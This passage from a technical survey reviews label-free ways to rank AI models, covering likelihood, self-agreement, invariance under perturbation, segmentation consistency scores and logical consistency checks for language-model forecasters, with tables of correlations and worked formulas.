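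The sampling scores need only the answers themselves, so they also work for models that hide their token probabilities. Tu and colleagues compared each model's original answer $P_{\text{ori}}$ with $T = 5$ random answers $P_i$ at a temperature of 0.7:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\text{sim}(P_i, P_{\text{ori}}).$$

If the similarity is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, this is the share of samples that match the original answer. The paper instead uses degrees of similarity, based on either word overlap (BLEU) or closeness in meaning measured with a language model (BERTScore). The BERTScore similarity between the letters "A" and "B" was 0.998, so one version added the full text of each option to its letter.

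The table gives mean Spearman correlations with accuracy. The figure for each type of benchmark is the average of the paper's results for the individual benchmarks of that type.

| Score | Multiple-choice | Free-form | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum negative log-likelihood | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Average negative log-likelihood | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Samples, word overlap | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
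| Samples, BERTScore | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Samples, BERTScore with option text | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy on the other benchmarks | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Both likelihood scores beat rankings carried over from other benchmarks. The gap was wider for weighted Kendall's tau, where maximum likelihood reached 0.69 and the other benchmarks 0.48. Sampling scores fell in between, at 0.51 to 0.56. The likelihood scores had their greatest advantage on OCR-VQA, where average likelihood reached 0.81 and the other benchmarks only 0.30. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, maximum likelihood reached 0.49, slightly below the other benchmarks at 0.54. Ranking by 50 labelled examples beat maximum likelihood on two of the four benchmarks where Tu and colleagues compared them.

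On multiple-choice questions, the first token was much more informative than the second-to-last, because the first is usually the option letter. Some models then write out the option in full, and these extra tokens are easy to predict, so they lower the average negative log-likelihood and can make a wordier model look more certain. Entropy over the whole vocabulary did slightly worse than likelihood, possibly because vocabularies range from 32,000 to 257,000 tokens, which makes entropies hard to compare even after rescaling.

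Tu and colleagues report absolute values of their correlations, which makes the scores easy to compare but could make likelihood and entropy look better than they are. A correlation of −0.9 between negative log-likelihood and accuracy means that the more confident models are more accurate. A correlation of +0.9 would mean that they are less accurate, but it would look the same in the table, and a user without labels would not know to reverse the ranking. The results for GPT-OSS show that the relationship between likelihood and accuracy can reverse within one model, though not that it did so here. The risk is greatest for weak correlations. If the 0.49 on MMMU had the wrong sign, the average for maximum likelihood would fall from 0.76 to 0.66, still above the 0.60 for other benchmarks.

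Tu and colleagues also warn that a developer could train a model to rank above better ones, for example by making it overconfident.

### Fifteen variants of one recipe

The second experiment compared 15 variants of LLaVA, a widely used multimodal model. The variants differed in details such as the image encoder, language model or training stages. The table compares the results with those for the 32 models from different series.

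| Score and candidates | AI2D | MMMU | TextVQA | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, 32 models | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Maximum likelihood, 15 variants | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Word overlap, 32 models | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Word overlap, 15 variants | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

Maximum likelihood ranked the variants almost perfectly on TextVQA, which tests reading text in pictures, but was of little use on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams. Tu and colleagues attribute much of this difference to the spread of accuracies, which was only 4 percentage points on AI2D but more than 20 on TextVQA.

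The correlation between a score and accuracy depends on how widely the models' accuracies are spread. Suppose a score equals a model's accuracy plus noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point, the Pearson correlation between score and accuracy is $1/\sqrt{1^2+2^2} = 0.45$. If they have a standard deviation of 6 points, the correlation is $6/\sqrt{6^2+2^2} = 0.95$ with the same noise. The ranking by measured accuracy is also less certain when models are close. AI2D has 3,088 questions, so a measured accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and some of the order within a 4-point range is due to chance.

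Spread cannot be the whole explanation, because word overlap still reached 0.63 on AI2D. Tu and colleagues suggest that small changes to training can greatly alter a model's token probabilities while barely changing its accuracy. Sampled answers may be less sensitive to such changes.

The score failed on AI2D, but even choosing the worst variant there would lose only about 4 points. It worked well on TextVQA, where a bad choice could lose more than 20. This is reassuring for someone choosing among versions of one model, though the evidence comes from a single recipe and four benchmarks.

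### Choosing prompts with GLaPE

Self-agreement can also help to choose a prompt for a single model. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2024) tested this in *GLaPE* with GPT-3.5, taking ten samples per question at a temperature of 0.7. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the most common answer made up an average of 82% of the samples when it was correct and 49% when it was incorrect. But some prompts led the model to give the same wrong answer repeatedly, and the mean Spearman correlation between prompts' self-agreement and their accuracy was only 0.31 over eight datasets.

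GLaPE corrects the scores by comparing prompts. If two prompts produce the same majority answer to a question, both answers are right or both are wrong, so a difference in self-agreement should count for little. Let $c_i$ be the majority share under prompt $i$ and $a_i$ the majority answer. With the paper's equal weights, GLaPE chooses the scores $f_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_i (f_i - c_i)^2 + \sum_{i<j,\; a_i = a_j} (f_i - f_j)^2.$$

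The first sum keeps each score close to the prompt's self-agreement, and the second brings the scores of prompts with the same answer closer together. In the paper's example, two prompts produce the correct answer, 31, with majority shares of 100% and 70%. Three others produce 36, with shares of 70%, 40% and 30%. The corrected scores, evidently calculated by counting each pair twice, are about 88 and 82 for the first two prompts and 50, 46 and 44 for the others. The two prompts that tied at 70 are now 32 points apart, and the one with the correct answer scores higher.

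The correction leaves the average score for each answer unchanged, so it helps only when wrong answers have lower average self-agreement than right ones. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, the correlation with accuracy rose from 0.29 to 0.88. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, it rose only from 0.14 to 0.18, because the average majority share was almost as high for wrong answers (91%) as for right ones (95%). For example, the model answered no under almost every prompt when asked whether Iggy Pop was named after his father, although both were named James Newell Osterberg.

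The mean correlation over the eight datasets was 0.53. The paper gives two correlations for MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems. Using the lower one (0.47 instead of 0.67) reduces the mean to 0.51. The prompts that GLaPE found were often about as good as those from the same search guided by labels. On GSM8K, its prompt reached 77.7% accuracy, against 76.6% for the label-guided search and 74.8% for the standard prompt "Let's think step by step." GLaPE still relied on some labels, because the balance between the two sums was chosen by comparing accuracy on GSM8K.

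### Ranking language models

More recent work applies related scores to language models, often by having them judge other models' answers. Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj (2025), in *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores*, tested 24 models as judges. Each judge compared answers from pairs of other models over many questions. If it preferred the same model of a pair in a fraction $p$ of the contests, its consistency for that pair was

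$$1 - 4p(1-p).$$

This is pair agreement, $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. But it measures agreement across different questions, so a judge that consistently prefers one model's style would also score highly.

The judges' consistency had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 with their own Elo ratings, which come from human votes between pairs of chatbot answers. The correlation was 0.74 among weak models, 0.76 among middling ones, and only 0.12 among the strongest. Although the groups were small and Elo ratings are noisy, consistency seems much better at separating strong models from weak ones than at choosing among strong ones. It also predicts general popularity, which may differ from accuracy on a particular task.

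A smaller comparison, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), had two models grade each response three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave identical grades for 97.3% of responses and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%, yet Qwen's grades were closer to human ratings. On mathematics, the correlation with human ratings was 0.03 for LLaMA and 0.51 for Qwen. Choosing the more consistent judge would have been a mistake here, but a comparison of only two models proves little about rankings in general.

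Other methods combine self-agreement with agreement between models. *ReasonerRank* (2025) scores each model's answer, explanation and supporting evidence, then refines the ranking using a consensus answer from the most reliable models. It reports better results than earlier label-free methods such as majority voting.

*Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback* (Chen, Yin and Tsang, 2025) compares a language model with a small "student" that labels each text by its similarity to a few examples. A text counts as consistent if the language model gives the same label as the student whether or not it sees the student's label first. Each model's score is the number of consistent texts divided by the number of inconsistent ones. The method is not fully label-free, because users label 5% of the data to provide the student's examples.

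The score picked the most accurate of four models on six of ten datasets. Its average selection regret was 1.4 percentage points, and its worst was 7.8. However, it picked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash all ten times, so a user who always chose Gemini would have done as well without computing any scores.

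## Stability of answers when the input is changed

Self-agreement cannot rank models that give the same output every time, as image classifiers and segmentation models normally do. Invariance can still separate such models, because the user changes the input instead of relying on randomness in the model. For $N$ inputs $x_i$ and a change $T$ that should leave the correct answer the same, invariance is

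$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = f(T(x_i))],$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's answer to $x$, and each term in the sum is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

A test of invariance applies ordinary changes, chosen in advance, to every candidate model, whereas a test of robustness to attack searches for whatever change will make one particular model fail. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary rewordings with random sampling turned off, so that only the wording could change the answers. With sampling on, a model that often gives different answers to the same prompt looks sensitive to wording even when the wording makes no difference.

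### The margin argument

Talks and colleagues explain why invariance might track accuracy. A classifier divides possible inputs into regions, one for each class. A good model's decision boundaries run through the gaps between the classes, so few inputs lie near them and small changes flip few answers. In new data the classes may have moved, so that a boundary now cuts through a cluster of cells that are all diseased. Many of those cells then lie close to the boundary, and a small change pushes some of them across it.

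An input's margin is its distance from the nearest boundary. Suppose the boundary is straight and the change is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The answer for an input with margin $m$ then flips with probability $\Phi(-m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares two invented models, one with a margin of 2 on every input and one with a margin of 1.

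| Noise ($\sigma$) | Flips, margin 2 | Flips, margin 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 points |
| 1 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 13.6 points |
| 10 | 42.1% | 46.0% | 3.9 points |

If the change is too weak, neither model switches its answers and the scores are tied. A user can detect this without labels, because every candidate will score almost exactly 1. If the change is too strong, both models answer almost at random, and sampling error can easily hide the small difference between them.

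The argument's weak point is that a margin measures how far an input is from the boundary, not whether it is on the correct side. The model in the earlier laboratory example that labels every cell diseased has no boundary near the data, so its invariance is perfect. Invariance therefore ranks models well only if bad models fail mostly because their boundaries run through the data.

### Effective Invariance

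Plain invariance counts a match between two near-certain answers the same as a match between two hesitant ones. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, proposed a score for image classifiers that also takes confidence into account. If a model gives an image the label $\hat{y}$ with probability $\hat{p}$, and gives the changed image the label $\hat{y}_t$ with probability $\hat{p}_t$, then

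$$\text{EI} = \begin{cases}\sqrt{\hat{p}\,\hat{p}_t} & \text{if } \hat{y} = \hat{y}_t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For example, a model might label an image "cat" with probability 0.9. If it still labels the image "cat" after the image is turned on its side, but with probability 0.4, it scores 0.6. If the label changes to "dog", it scores 0. The model's Effective Invariance is its average score over all the images.

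Deng, Gould and Zheng tested 150 models on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and on seven variations of it, including sketches, artworks and blurred pictures. They either rotated the images by quarter-turns or removed the colour, and measured how stable each model's answers were. On most of the test sets, the Spearman correlation between stability and accuracy was above 0.84 for rotation and above 0.82 for colour removal. On the two hardest sets, where 83 of the models were less than 20% accurate, it was between 0.70 and 0.86.

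They also tried Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Lower divergence should mean higher accuracy, and on the original ImageNet images the Pearson correlation between the two was −0.86. On three of the variations it was −0.17, 0.13 and −0.30, while the correlation between Effective Invariance and accuracy stayed above 0.9. On hard images, a model often spreads its probability over many classes both before and after the change, so the divergence is low even if the top class is different.

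These results probably overstate how well the score would separate closely matched models. The 150 models ranged from old, small networks to recent ones trained on far more data, and the extra data tended to raise both accuracy and invariance.

Training can also produce invariance without accuracy. Deng, Gould and Zheng warn that networks designed to ignore rotation may not fit the trend. They also tested 14 versions of one network, ResNet-50, trained on artificially altered images. These followed the trend on ImageNet but strayed from it on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, perhaps partly because its makers picked photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong.

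Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, tested a similar idea on text as well as images. They made ten altered copies of each input, for example by translating text into another language and back, and measured the share that received the model's most common answer. This is the majority share computed over altered inputs instead of repeated samples. Across 3,222 models, the score beat the alternatives in all but one combination of setting and measure.

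However, Ng and colleagues trained many of the text models on data in which they had replaced some labels at random. In most experiments, they needed this to get a wide enough range of accuracies. They also note that such noise makes a model's answers less stable, so part of the correlation may come from how they made the models.

### Ranking segmentation models

A segmentation model in effect classifies every pixel, so the same approach can work for the laboratory's cell images. The method of Talks and colleagues has five steps:

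1. Run each model on every unlabelled image.
2. Run it again after a small perturbation. This can be a change to the image, such as added noise or a different brightness, or test-time dropout, which switches off a random share of the model's internal features.
3. Compare the two predictions on the foreground pixels, meaning those that either prediction assigns to the structure of interest.
4. Average the scores over the perturbations of each image, then take the median over all the images.
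5. Rank the models from the highest median to the lowest.

The simplest comparison counts flips:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\text{foreground pixels that changed}}{\text{all foreground pixels}}.$$

If 80 of 1,000 foreground pixels change, the score is $1 - 80/1000 = 0.92$. Leaving out the background matters because most of an image is often background that is easy for any model to label. Over all 65,536 pixels of a 256-by-256 image, the same 80 changes would give a score of 0.999, and nearly every model would appear excellent. Using the median keeps a few unusual images from deciding the result.

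A second version applies Effective Invariance to each foreground pixel, so it also depends on the model's confidence. When there are several classes, such as different parts of the jaw, both versions average their scores. Dropout requires access to the model's internals, but adding noise to the image does not, so it works even with a model that the user can reach only through a web service.

Pixel flips are not enough when the task is to separate individual cells. A model may number the same cell 3 in one run and 7 in the next, which is not a real change. It may also merge two touching cells without changing any pixel from cell to background, which is a serious one. Talks and colleagues therefore use a version of the Rand index, which looks at pairs of pixels and checks whether both predictions put them in the same object. Let $w_{k\ell}$ be the share of foreground pixels in object $k$ of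 the perturbed prediction and object $\ell$ of the original, and let $\tilde{s}_k$ and $\hat{s}_\ell$ be the total shares in those objects. With equal weight on wrongly splitting and wrongly merging objects, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_{k,\ell} w_{k\ell}^2}{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \tilde{s}_k^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_\ell \hat{s}_\ell^2}.$$

Suppose the original prediction contains two cells of equal size and the perturbed one merges them. The numerator is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$ and the denominator is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, so the Rand score is 0.67. Counting flips would give a perfect score of 1. If the two cells only swap numbers, the Rand score is 1, as it should be.

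### How well the segmentation rankings worked

The table gives Spearman correlations with true performance. The correlations for mitochondria (the structures that supply a cell's energy) and for cell nuclei are each averaged over four datasets. ToothFairy2 is a public challenge with 3D scans of the human jaw, and its eight models include two of the top entries. The ranges cover different perturbations and both ways of comparing pixels.

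| Task | Models | Consistency scores | Transfer Score | Nuclear norm | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitochondria | 15 | 0.83 to 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.07 |
| Nuclei | 7 | 0.77 to 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.17 | −0.29 |
| ToothFairy2 | 8 | 0.83 to 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

The three rivals also need no labels. Transfer Score combines a check for bias towards certain classes with measures of how useful the model's internal features are on the new data. The nuclear norm is higher when predictions are both confident and varied, while dispersion measures how far apart the classes lie in the model's features. Talks and colleagues also turned the mitochondria task into classification, in which a model predicted only whether a patch contained any mitochondria. The rival scores tracked performance well on this version, so the difficulty seems to come from segmentation and not from microscope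 images.

Most of the scores that use labels to predict how well a model will transfer also failed on these tasks. The exception was LEEP, which reached 0.96 on mitochondria but 0.77 on nuclei, no better than the label-free scores.

For models that separate individual objects, the Rand version reached average correlations of 0.83 on cells and 0.83 to 0.85 on nuclei. A rival method that builds a reference answer from several models' predictions reached 0.16 on cells and 0.53 on nuclei. The Rand version also correctly ranked the five published candidates for the Covid-IF images, the example at the start of the report. A random ordering of five models would be correct one time in 120, so this is good evidence, but it comes from only one dataset.

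The strength of the perturbation mattered at the extremes. On one set of nuclei, the correlation for pixel flips was 0.18 with the weakest noise and 0.89 with the strongest. On mitochondria, by contrast, raising the share of features switched off by dropout from 5% to 10% lowered the correlation for the confidence-weighted score from 0.83 to 0.65 on human tissue and from 0.91 to 0.71 on one set of rat tissue. Most settings between these extremes gave similar results, so a user does not have to find the best strength.

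### Stable but wrong segmentations

Some models label an entire image as foreground or as background, which Talks and colleagues call mode collapse. A small perturbation rarely changes such a prediction, so the model can score very highly. Most of the resulting ranking errors affected the order of the weaker models, but a collapsed model could also come first. Talks and colleagues suggest checking whether a model's predictions differ from those of the other candidates. A simpler safeguard is to look at a few predicted outlines before trusting the ranking, since a completely filled or empty image is obvious.

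A model that outlines the wrong structure is harder to spot. Talks and colleagues found this problem after adapting 12 mitochondria models to new data through self-training. In this method, one copy of the model (the teacher) labels the new images, and another copy (the student) learns to reproduce those labels even when the images vary. The teacher's parameters then move gradually towards the student's. After this training, the consistency score still had Spearman correlations of 0.81 to 0.91 with performance on three datasets, but only 0.24 on the fourth, which shows fruit-fly nerve tissue.

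A few models, all originally trained on the same rat-brain dataset, caused much of the drop. They consistently outlined structures in the fly tissue that were not mitochondria, and self-training reinforced the mistake. The correlation on the fly tissue was 0.47 after a different method, which only adjusts the model's internal averages to match the new images and does not train for consistency. Once a model has been trained to give stable answers, stability is weaker evidence that the answers are right.

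### Changes that should alter the answer

Text can be changed in many more ways, some of which should affect the output and some of which should not. Jain, Saifullah and colleagues (2023) used both kinds of change in *Bring Your Own Data!* to evaluate language models on ordinary, unlabelled text. They call this self-supervised evaluation because comparing the original and altered text takes the place of an answer key.

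| Change to the text | What a good model should do |
|---|---|
| Add "not" to a true statement | Find the text less likely |
| Replace the two preceding sentences with random ones | Change its predictions |
| Swap two words in a sentence | Change its predictions |
| Divide the same text into different tokens | Keep its predictions |
| Add profanity to the prompt | Keep its reply free of profanity |

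The negation test is the closest to measuring accuracy. It takes a factual sentence such as "April is the fourth month of the year" and inserts "not" after "is". A model that has learned the fact should find the new sentence less likely. If $x_i$ is the original sentence and $x_i'$ the negated one, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\log \text{ppl}(x_i') - \log \text{ppl}(x_i)\bigr],$$

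where $\log \text{ppl}$, the logarithm of perplexity, is the average negative log-likelihood per token from the previous section. Some models react strongly to the word "not" whatever the sentence means. Jain and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the average size of the change when they negated sentences that were neither clearly true nor clearly false.

The score, computed on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, closely followed accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, across models of many sizes and families. Larger models generally did better on both, so part of this match may reflect size.

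Two models did not fit the pattern. Cohere's command model scored low relative to its accuracy, while text-ada-001, a very small OpenAI model, scored high. Cohere's model answered "Fish" both when asked what type of creature a sterlet is and when asked what type it is not. The small model changed its answer almost every time a question was negated, apparently in response to the word "not" itself.

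A model that ignores its input will pass every invariance test and fail every test in which the answer should change, so using both kinds of test would expose it. Jain and colleagues suspect that some of their smallest models were insensitive to any kind of change. But the negation test works only if most of the original text is true, so it would suit a medical textbook much better than fan fiction.

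### Rewording the question

For questions that have answers, the most direct test of stability is to reword them. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 language models six versions of each question from six multiple-choice benchmarks. They measured the share of questions for which a model chose the same option in all six versions. Among models with more than about 15 billion parameters, this share had a Pearson correlation of 0.79 with accuracy. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, so the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate.

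A possible reason is that four of the small models chose the same option number for every question. They had exactly the same accuracies as one another on all six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%, which is what this would produce. Rewording would not change such answers, so these models would have perfect invariance. Part of the 0.79 correlation may also come from some benchmarks being harder for every model, since each model appears once for every benchmark.

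Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on reworded questions that required a written answer. Software checked that each rewording kept the original meaning, and people who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed with it 92% to 98% of the time. Calculated from the published results, the Spearman correlation between a model's accuracy and its stability is about 0.92 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It is −0.21 on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that most of the models usually failed to answer correctly.

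Ranking models by stability on SimpleQA would have chosen one that almost never answered. Rewording changed the grade (correct, incorrect or not attempted) on only 4% of questions for Llama 3.1 8B and 5% for Qwen2.5 7B, the two most stable models, but both were right less than 1% of the time. In a related test on some of the same questions, both declined to answer more than 95% of the time. GPT-4.1 was by far the most accurate model, at 38%, but its grades varied on 30% of questions.

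A user can count refusals without labels and leave them out of the score, but the grades require labels and count two different wrong answers as a match. Comparing the answers directly would penalise a model that guesses differently each time, so a label-free score might do better than −0.21.

### Reordering the options

Changing the order of the options reveals whether a model always chooses the same position, because a different answer appears there each time. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) rotated the options through every position and counted a question as flipped unless the model chose the same answer each time. They used MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

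| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU flips | ARC accuracy | ARC flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 94.5% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 95.8% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 89.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 77.2% | 30.0% |

Ranking the models by their flips gives the correct order on ARC. On MMLU it reverses the top two, which gives a selection regret of 2.6 percentage points. This is a good result, but there are only four models, and the weaker two are easy to tell apart from the top two.

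The flip rate was a poor guide to the best way of prompting a single model. In one method, GPT-4.1 mini first answered each MMLU question without seeing the options, and then a language model matched its reply to one of them. This lowered the flip rate by 7.6 percentage points but left accuracy almost unchanged. When simpler software did the matching by comparing the text, the order of the options could not affect the result, so the flip rate was zero for every model, but accuracy fell sharply. Asking Llama to reason before answering raised its accuracy by 6.5 percentage points but barely changed its flip rate.

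Models can also be equally stable but differ in accuracy. *SCORE* (2025) reordered the answer options in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B both had a consistency of 76%, but Llama 3.1 70B's average accuracy was 9.6% higher.

### Translating the question

A correct answer should also stay the same when the question is translated. For multiple-choice questions, *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) ranks the options by the probability a model gives them in each of two languages, then calculates the Spearman correlation between the rankings. For written answers, *Found in Translation* (2025) translates the replies into English so that ordinary English-language tools can compare them. Across 30 languages, it found that the stronger proprietary models were more consistent than open-weight ones.

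*MuBench* (2025) extended the comparison to 61 languages and found that more accurate models generally gave more consistent answers. But on MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4o was about as consistent as several open models, or more so, despite being less accurate.

A researcher studying consistency itself has to separate it from accuracy. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) does this by accounting for whether the two answers in each pair are both right, both wrong, or one right and one wrong.

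Translation is a less neutral change than rewording or reordering. A model may do very well in English and poorly in Swahili because its training data contained little Swahili. A low consistency score would correctly signal a problem for someone who needs both languages, but it could lead someone who needs only English to reject the best model.

*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) takes only the claims that a model judges correctly in English and measures how many it still judges correctly in another language, so that a model is not rewarded for repeating an error in both languages. This measure requires knowing the correct answers.

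## Consistency between answers to related questions

A model that gives the same answer to everything passes every test of invariance. Asking questions whose correct answers differ but constrain one another can reveal this flaw. If a forecasting model gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning an election, it should give them a 30% chance of not winning and at least a 70% chance of being on the ballot. A judge that prefers essay A to B, and B to C, should prefer A to C. Answers that satisfy such constraints are logically consistent.

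*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives a general form for such rules. Suppose that whenever some inputs satisfy a relation $P$, their correct answers must satisfy a relation $Q$. A model is consistent if its answers to such inputs always satisfy $Q$ too.

Invariance is the special case of consistency in which the inputs mean the same thing and the answers must match. A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong but does not show which one.

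### Checks for answers that people cannot verify

Fluri and colleagues tested models on tasks where people cannot supply reliable labels. One task was judging chess positions, which the program Leela Chess Zero does far better than any human. Leela rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the rating. Leela's rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 such positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

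Giving Leela eight times as much search, which makes it stronger, cut these and similar failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. But Fluri and colleagues warn that the ratings of another program, Stockfish, are not directly comparable with Leela's. Consistency can therefore increase as one program gets stronger without showing which of two programs is stronger.

The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail but granted it after they made the suspect's criminal record worse. This 5% failure rate was much lower than in forecasting, probably because each suspect was described by only a few facts and the model could apply a simple rule. A consistent rule can still be a bad one, since a model that refused bail to everyone would never fail this test.

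For forecasts, the table gives the share of cases with a strong violation (more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1). For the last column, GPT-4 was prompted to work out the opposite question and answer it together with the original.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, opposite question added |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation sum to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording changes nothing | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
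| Records and running totals never go backwards | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

GPT-4 was more consistent on every rule, though only slightly on the last. The special prompt nearly eliminated negation failures but did not help with the other rules, so a good score on one check may reflect the prompt more than the model.

### Inconsistency as a guaranteed profit

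A ranking needs one score per model, and it isn't obvious how to add a negation failure to a failure of Bayes' rule. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) treat the model's probabilities as prices in a betting market and measure both failures by the largest profit a trader could guarantee.

In their market, a trader who moves an event's probability from $p_0$ to $p'$ earns $\log(p'/p_0)$ if the event happens and $\log\frac{1-p'}{1-p_0}$ if it doesn't. If a model gives an event probability $a$ and its negation probability $b$, the guaranteed profit is

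$$-2\log\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)b}\right).$$

This is zero when $a + b = 1$. Suppose instead that the model gives an event 0.5 and its negation 0.6. The trader moves them to 0.4495 and 0.5505. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.1065 on the first bet and gains 0.1167 on the second. If it doesn't, the trader gains 0.0962 and loses 0.0861. The profit is about 0.01 either way.

Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also have a sum 0.1 away from 1, but their score is about 0.057 because the measure gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. Paleka and colleagues count any profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation check more than half the time.

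### The forecaster that always answers 50%

A forecaster that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question passes the negation check, even though its answers are useless. The table shows how this forecaster does on all ten of the paper's checks. The last two columns give the correlation, across real forecasters, between guaranteed profit on each check and later forecasting error. A positive correlation means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

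| Check | Requirement | Always 50% | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Passes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same probability for both wordings | Passes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | Passes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | Passes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) is possible given P(A) and P(B) | Passes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
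| Or | P(A or B) is possible given P(A) and P(B) | Passes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | Fails: 0.5 and 1 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | Fails: 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three events | Fails: 0.125 and 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of its values with and without B | Passes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
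| All ten | | Fails | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Seven of the ten checks fail to detect the useless forecaster. The three that detect it also had the highest correlations with error on the news questions. Perhaps weak forecasters tend to hedge towards 50%, and only these three checks penalise hedging.

However, no set of logical checks can catch every bad forecaster. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that a forecaster who is certain of one absurd outcome, such as every share price rising by exactly 150%, is consistent. Anyone who imagines a single future in detail and gives 100% to everything in it and 0% to everything else would pass all ten checks.

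### How well consistency ranks forecasters

Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on questions that had resolved by August 2024. They measured error by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). They excluded any forecaster that scored above 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%, because including such poor forecasters would have made the correlations look better.

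The conditional check's correlation of 0.92 is the highest of many, and it fell to 0.71 on the news questions. Strong models also tend to do well at everything. Error on MMLU, the general knowledge test, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with forecasting error on the two sets of questions, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten checks. A second measure, which counts how many standard deviations the forecasts are from consistency, had higher correlations, 0.85 and 0.66.

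Andrews and Sarkar ran a newer test with 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model saw a stock's last 60 daily returns and gave probabilities for the next one. The possible returns fell into four ranges, which give 14 events such as "range 1 or 2". Let $p_i$ be the stated probability of event $i$, $b_i$ the stake on it (negative for a bet against), and $M_{ij}$ equal to 1 if event $i$ happens when the return falls in range $j$ and 0 otherwise. The inconsistency score is the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked:

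$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\ \min_j \sum_i b_i(M_{ij} - p_i).$$

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a bettor can make a guaranteed profit against a set of forecasts exactly when no probability distribution fits them all. In one case, a model gave the two middle ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 but gave their union 0.8167, which is 0.0334 more than their sum. A bettor could profit by placing three bets at the model's odds, one on each middle range and one against the union, each returning a third of a unit if it wins. Exactly one bet always wins, for a profit of 0.0111 units.

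The rankings of the 15 models by profit score and by Brier score had a Spearman correlation of 0.91. The profit scores ranged from 0.002 to 0.199, while the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Some models may have seen the actual returns in training, which would make them both consistent and accurate and so raise the correlation.

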